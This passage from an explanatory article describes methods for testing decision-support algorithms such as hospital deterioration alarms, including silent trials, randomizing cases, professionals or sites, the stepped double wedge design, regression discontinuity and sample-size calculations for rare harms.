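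A more basic problem is that the pilot in a recording can't respond. If the software had pulled the aircraft up on its first approach, the pilot might have flown the next one differently, switched the system off, or been startled and lost control near the runway. The count of 6,757 activations doesn't account for any of these reactions. Tests of spoken warnings on recorded cooking videos have the same limitation. The crash simulations didn't include a human pilot either, so the 98.45% applies only to a fully automatic version. A version that told the pilot to climb would also depend on how quickly the pilot obeyed.

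Past records can sometimes show what a different policy would have achieved, if people happened to do what that policy recommends in some of the cases. *Off-policy evaluation* gives those cases extra weight so that they stand in for all the others. If $\pi(x_i)$ is what the new policy would do in case $i$, $a_i$ is what people did, $y_i$ is the outcome, and $p(a_i \mid x_i)$ is how often people did that in similar cases, the estimated average outcome under the new policy is

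$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\pi(x_i)} \frac{y_i}{p(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

For example, if staff called a pharmacist about one in five orders of a certain kind, each order they called about counts five times in estimating what would happen if they always called. The method fails if staff had reasons for calling that aren't in the record. If they called mainly about the sickest patients, and the record doesn't show how sick those patients were, calling a pharmacist will look harmful.

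### Silent deployment

The next step is to run the system on live cases and hide its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test of a model that uses ultrasound images of babies' swollen kidneys to predict which will need surgery. On images held back from the original data, the probability that the model would rank a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't was 0.90. In the silent trial it was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney.

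The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the problem in the right kidney. Giving the model each baby's age and the affected side raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85.

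After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. It caught 97% of the 75 kidneys that needed surgery but also flagged 46% of the 636 that didn't, so only about one flag in five was right. That would make it a poor alarm, but it could still be useful for the team's purpose, which was partly to spare low-risk babies invasive tests.

A silent trial can also expose mistakes in how researchers chose their data. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, gives the example of excluding patients based on information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction. A model might do well on past patients because its developers left out everyone who went home within a day, but on a live ward it has to score those patients too.

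The trial should run long enough to detect changes over time. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly results from a six-month silent deployment covering 1,052 admissions.

Designers can also use the hidden log to set the threshold. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of the purposes of silent trials. For each possible threshold, the log shows the number of alarms per day, the share that were correct and the number of patients missed. It can also show how many correct alarms came after staff had already noticed the problem, which an accuracy score leaves out.

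Accuracy is easier to measure before launch than afterwards, because a successful alarm can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would deteriorate without help. If staff respond and prevent 20 of those cases, only 10 flagged patients deteriorate, and the system's positive predictive value appears to fall from 30% to 10%. The hospital might then turn off an effective alarm because it looks inaccurate. To avoid this mistake, it can keep the alarm hidden in a comparison group of cases, as the kidney-injury trials and Penda's quality study did.

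Hidden alarms raise an ethical problem because some will correctly identify a person in danger. One of the patients who died during Penda's study had a clinician whose red alerts were hidden. Before a silent trial starts, someone has to decide whether anyone will watch the output and, if so, when they should step in.

### Randomizing cases, professionals or sites

Silent deployment can't show how people will respond to the output, so the next step is a trial in which some of them see it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithms that advise people. Researchers randomized the professionals or other participants in 189 trials, individual cases in 52, and whole groups such as sites in 11. Nearly all the rest compared people before and after they got the algorithm's help.

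Randomizing cases is efficient because each doctor sees the alert for some patients and not for others, so differences between doctors largely cancel out. But a doctor who has just seen several kidney alerts may check the next patient's kidneys even though the software is hiding that patient's alert. Patients without alerts then benefit too, and the trial underestimates the alerts' effect. If the alerts instead tire doctors, the trial can overestimate the alerts' value, because doctors see only half as many as they would in normal use.

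Randomizing professionals, as in the Penda trial, puts all of a doctor's cases in the same group, so they can't affect each other across groups. But a doctor without the system can still pick up habits from a colleague who has it. The two groups may also compete for the same resources. If alerts lead to flagged patients getting the last intensive-care beds, patients without alerts do worse, and the trial shows a benefit even if the hospital saves no more lives overall.

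Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole sites when people are likely to affect each other in these ways. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti (2025) similarly randomized hospital units to test warnings based on nurses' records. But units within a hospital aren't always separate enough to prevent these effects. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a plan for a study of a similar alarm in six units, notes that nurses there spend most of the day in one unit while physicians move among many. If only some units had the alarm, the same physician would often work both with and without it.

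### Four effects of repeated use

Only 51 of the 274 trials addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm, although every trial had participants who used it more than once. The count may be slightly off because an AI tool did the first search and screening for this review, and one person checked and corrected its results. The shortage is unsurprising, since three-quarters of the trials took place in artificial settings and the median participant made 28 decisions, which is very few for studying alert fatigue.

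Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial could measure. $Y_t$ is the average outcome at time $t$. Each person's history is a string of ones and zeros ending with the current case, where 1 is a case with help and 0 is a case without.

$$\text{Global:}\quad \tau_t = Y_t(1,\dots,1,1) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,0)$$

$$\text{Immediate:}\quad \delta_t = Y_t(0,\dots,0,1) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,0)$$

$$\text{Habituation:}\quad \Delta_t = Y_t(1,\dots,1,1) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,1)$$

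$$\text{Skilling:}\quad \lambda_t = Y_t(1,\dots,1,0) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,0)$$

Suppose doctors make errors in 10% of cases if they have never had AI help, 7% when they first get it, 9% after they have used it for a long time, and 12% if they then lose it.

| Effect | Comparison | Calculation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Long use with no use | 9 − 10 | −1 |
| Immediate | First use with no use | 7 − 10 | −3 |
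| Habituation | Long use with first use | 9 − 7 | +2 |
| Skilling | Help removed with no use | 12 − 10 | +2 |

These are changes in error rates, so a minus sign means improvement. The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here −3 + 2 = −1.

If a trial reported only the global effect, the system would seem barely worth having. The other figures show that it can do three times as much good, but that most of the benefit disappears with use. When the benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest extra training, or giving advice only when it is most likely to help. If a system did harm at first and became useful later, the remedy would be to let people practise before they use it on real cases. The figures don't show why the benefit faded. Doctors might be trusting the system too much or ignoring it, and the researchers would have to interview them or examine their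 decisions to find out.

The skilling effect matters whenever the system might be unavailable. With these numbers, doctors err in 9% of cases when the system is available and 12% when it isn't, so it has to be available for more than two-thirds of cases to result in fewer errors than never having had it. The Polish colonoscopy study looked for this kind of loss, but it compared the same centres at two different times. Measuring the skilling effect properly requires comparing doctors who have lost the system with doctors who never had it, during the same period.

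The example also shows that randomizing by case can greatly overstate the benefit of help. Suppose that seeing help in half of their cases takes doctors halfway through both changes. Their error rate is then 8% with help and 11% without it. The measured improvement is 3 percentage points, three times the true long-term benefit, because the doctors handling the unaided cases have already lost some of their skill.

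In other situations, randomizing by case makes a system look worse than it is. Wang and Baiocchi model doctors who agree with an algorithm more often the more they have used it. If $p$ is the share of cases with help, $\mu$ the share of recommendations that are right, and $\beta$ the rise in agreement after constant use, a long trial underestimates the benefit by

$$(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta$$

If doctors get help in half the cases from an algorithm that is right 80% of the time, and their agreement with it rises by 20 points, the trial would miss 6 percentage points of benefit. Growing agreement improves decisions in this model because the algorithm is usually right. In a model where doctors instead lose trust each time the algorithm makes a mistake, the trial overestimates the benefit.

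### The stepped double wedge

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design. Some professionals always have help and some never do. Others start without it and get it at different times, and a last set start with it and lose it at different times. A trial with five periods would include groups like these:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
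|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Help | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Never | None | None | None | None | None |
| Starts in period 3 | None | None | Help | Help | Help |
| Stops in period 3 | Help | Help | None | None | None |

The full design also has groups that start or stop in periods 2, 4 and 5. In period 3, comparing doctors who have had help throughout with those who have never had it gives the global effect. Comparing new starters with doctors who have never had help gives the immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with new starters gives the habituation effect. Comparing doctors who have just lost help with those who never had it gives the skilling effect. Until they switch, doctors who will start later count as "never" and those who will stop later count as "always", so both can be included in these comparisons.

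Having new starters in every period also separates habituation from other changes. Suppose the global effect shrinks from −4 points in the first period to −1 in the last, and doctors who first get help in the last period improve by only 3 points. Habituation then accounts for two of the three lost points. The other point was lost for reasons unrelated to using the system, perhaps because the doctors had become more experienced or the patients had changed.

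The drawback is that each comparison uses only some of the people. Wang and Baiocchi derive the way of dividing people among the groups that does best in the worst case. With 100 doctors and five periods, their formulas put about 15 in the "never" group and 12 in the "always" group, while 42 start partway through and 30 stop. The estimates of the immediate and skilling effects depend on the doctors who switch, and only seven to twelve do so at each step.

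Randomizing by case can still be the better choice for a small trial that only needs the global effect, since a slightly biased estimate may be closer to the truth than a very noisy one. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, the double wedge became more accurate than randomizing by case at about 175 professionals when past use had a strong influence, 833 when it was moderate and 3,678 when it was weak. The median trial in their review had 89 professionals. Randomizing professionals to have help always or never is also a good way to measure the global effect, but it can't measure the other three effects.

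The design also assumes that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial and that professionals don't influence each other. A language model that its maker updates every few months breaks the first assumption, because doctors who start later would be using a different system.

### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

Hospitals often introduce an alarm everywhere at once, so patients can't be randomized. A comparison of patients before and after, like the one at RWJBarnabas, then mixes the alarm's effect with the effects of everything else that changed. If the alarm goes off only above a fixed score, a better method is *regression discontinuity*, which compares patients just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly equally ill, but only patients above the threshold set off the alarm.

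Suppose the threshold is a score of 60. Researchers plot how often patients have an emergency at each score, fit one line to the points below 60 and another to the points above, and measure the gap where the lines meet the threshold. If $Y$ is the outcome, $s$ the score and $c$ the threshold, the effect is

$$\lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid s]$$

Without an alarm, the risk should rise smoothly with the score. If the risk approaches 40% as the score nears the alarm threshold but is 30% just above it, the alarm has probably lowered the risk by 10 percentage points. This holds only if nothing else changes at the threshold and staff can't move patients across it, for example by measuring a borderline patient's pulse again.

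Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used this method in four wards of a Stanford hospital. They tested an alarm that prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient together. The alarm was based on the Epic Deterioration Index, the score RWJBarnabas uses. Hundreds of hospitals use the index, but the paper cites a review finding that only one trial of any such warning score had randomized patients.

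The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to the wards. At the threshold, the alarm lowered the risk of an "escalation in care" by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The patients' measured characteristics didn't change abruptly at the threshold, which supports the comparison.

The result applies to patients near the threshold, not to those who are much sicker. But patients near the threshold are the right ones to study when deciding where to set it. If the alarm helps people who only just set it off a lot, the hospital should consider lowering the threshold.

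The outcome is harder to interpret. An escalation could be a cardiac arrest, a move to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. An arrest is always bad for the patient, but staff decide whether to call the team, and the alarm could affect that decision without changing anyone's health. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 30 have only a team call, eight go to intensive care and two have an arrest. If the alarm brings a doctor to the bedside and staff then make 10 fewer of these calls, escalations fall from 40% to 30%, although just as many patients go to intensive care or have an arrest. The fall could mean that early treatment worked, that the doctor did what the team would have done, or that staff failed to call when they should have.

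The alarm at RWJBarnabas was meant to bring the response team to more patients, so a rise in visits was a sign that it was working, whereas the Stanford study counted such visits as failures. Studies can avoid this confusion by reporting team visits separately from arrests, deaths and moves to intensive care. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor who reviewed the Stanford study for The Hospitalist, points out that deaths didn't fall and that the study couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the new routine for nurses and doctors.

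### Rare harms and sample size

Researchers combine outcomes partly because the worst ones are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two groups, a trial needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{d^2}$$

cases in each group, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

| Difference to detect | Cases needed in each group |
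|---|---|
| Errors fall from 10% to 7% | 1,400 |
| Errors fall from 10% to 9% | 14,000 |
| Deaths rise from 0.1% to 0.125% | 290,000 |

The first two rows show the immediate and global effects from the earlier example. A short trial with 1,400 cases in each group would have a good chance of detecting the benefit of first use, but a trial of the same size among long-term users would probably miss the benefit that remains. The last row shows a 25% increase in deaths, which hardly any trial of an alert could detect.

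These numbers apply only if every case is independent. Patients at the same site tend to have similar results, so a trial that randomizes sites needs more patients. The usual correction multiplies the total by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per site and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are. With 200 patients per site and a $\rho$ of only 0.02, the trial needs about five times as many patients.

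Even if nothing goes wrong in $n$ cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about $3/n$. The 0.2% limit for failures of the F-16's system comes from this rule. If a hospital tried an automatic change to prescriptions 1,000 times without a death, the change could still be causing as many as three deaths per 1,000 uses.

Simulation can produce thousands of dangerous situations, but only those that someone thought to include, as Boeing's incomplete tests of MCAS showed. In a trial, it helps to count the steps that lead to harm as well as the harm itself. The board monitoring the trial of the warfarin block stopped it because four treatments were delayed, without waiting for a death.

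Detecting the rarest harms requires monitoring everyone who uses the system after launch, because no smaller sample is adequate. The monitoring needs a way to report suspected harm, someone with the authority to switch the system off, and a record of every intervention and what the person did next. If the benefit of some alerts is still in doubt, a hospital can also keep hiding a small random share of them to check whether they still help after a year.

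### What a report of a test should state

Researchers already have checklists for reporting trials. Rossetti followed the general one for randomized trials and its extensions for AI, for randomizing groups and for trials in everyday practice. A reader trying to judge an intervention policy needs to know at least:

- the exact policy, including the threshold, the form of the intervention, the software version and any changes during the test
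- what the researchers randomized, and how people in one group could have affected the other
- how often the system intervened per person per day, how often it was right and how many cases it missed
- what people did in response, at first and after long use
- what came with the system, such as training, extra staff or a new routine
- what happened to the people the system was meant to protect, with harms listed separately and with the range of effects the data allow
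- how well professionals worked when the system was taken away
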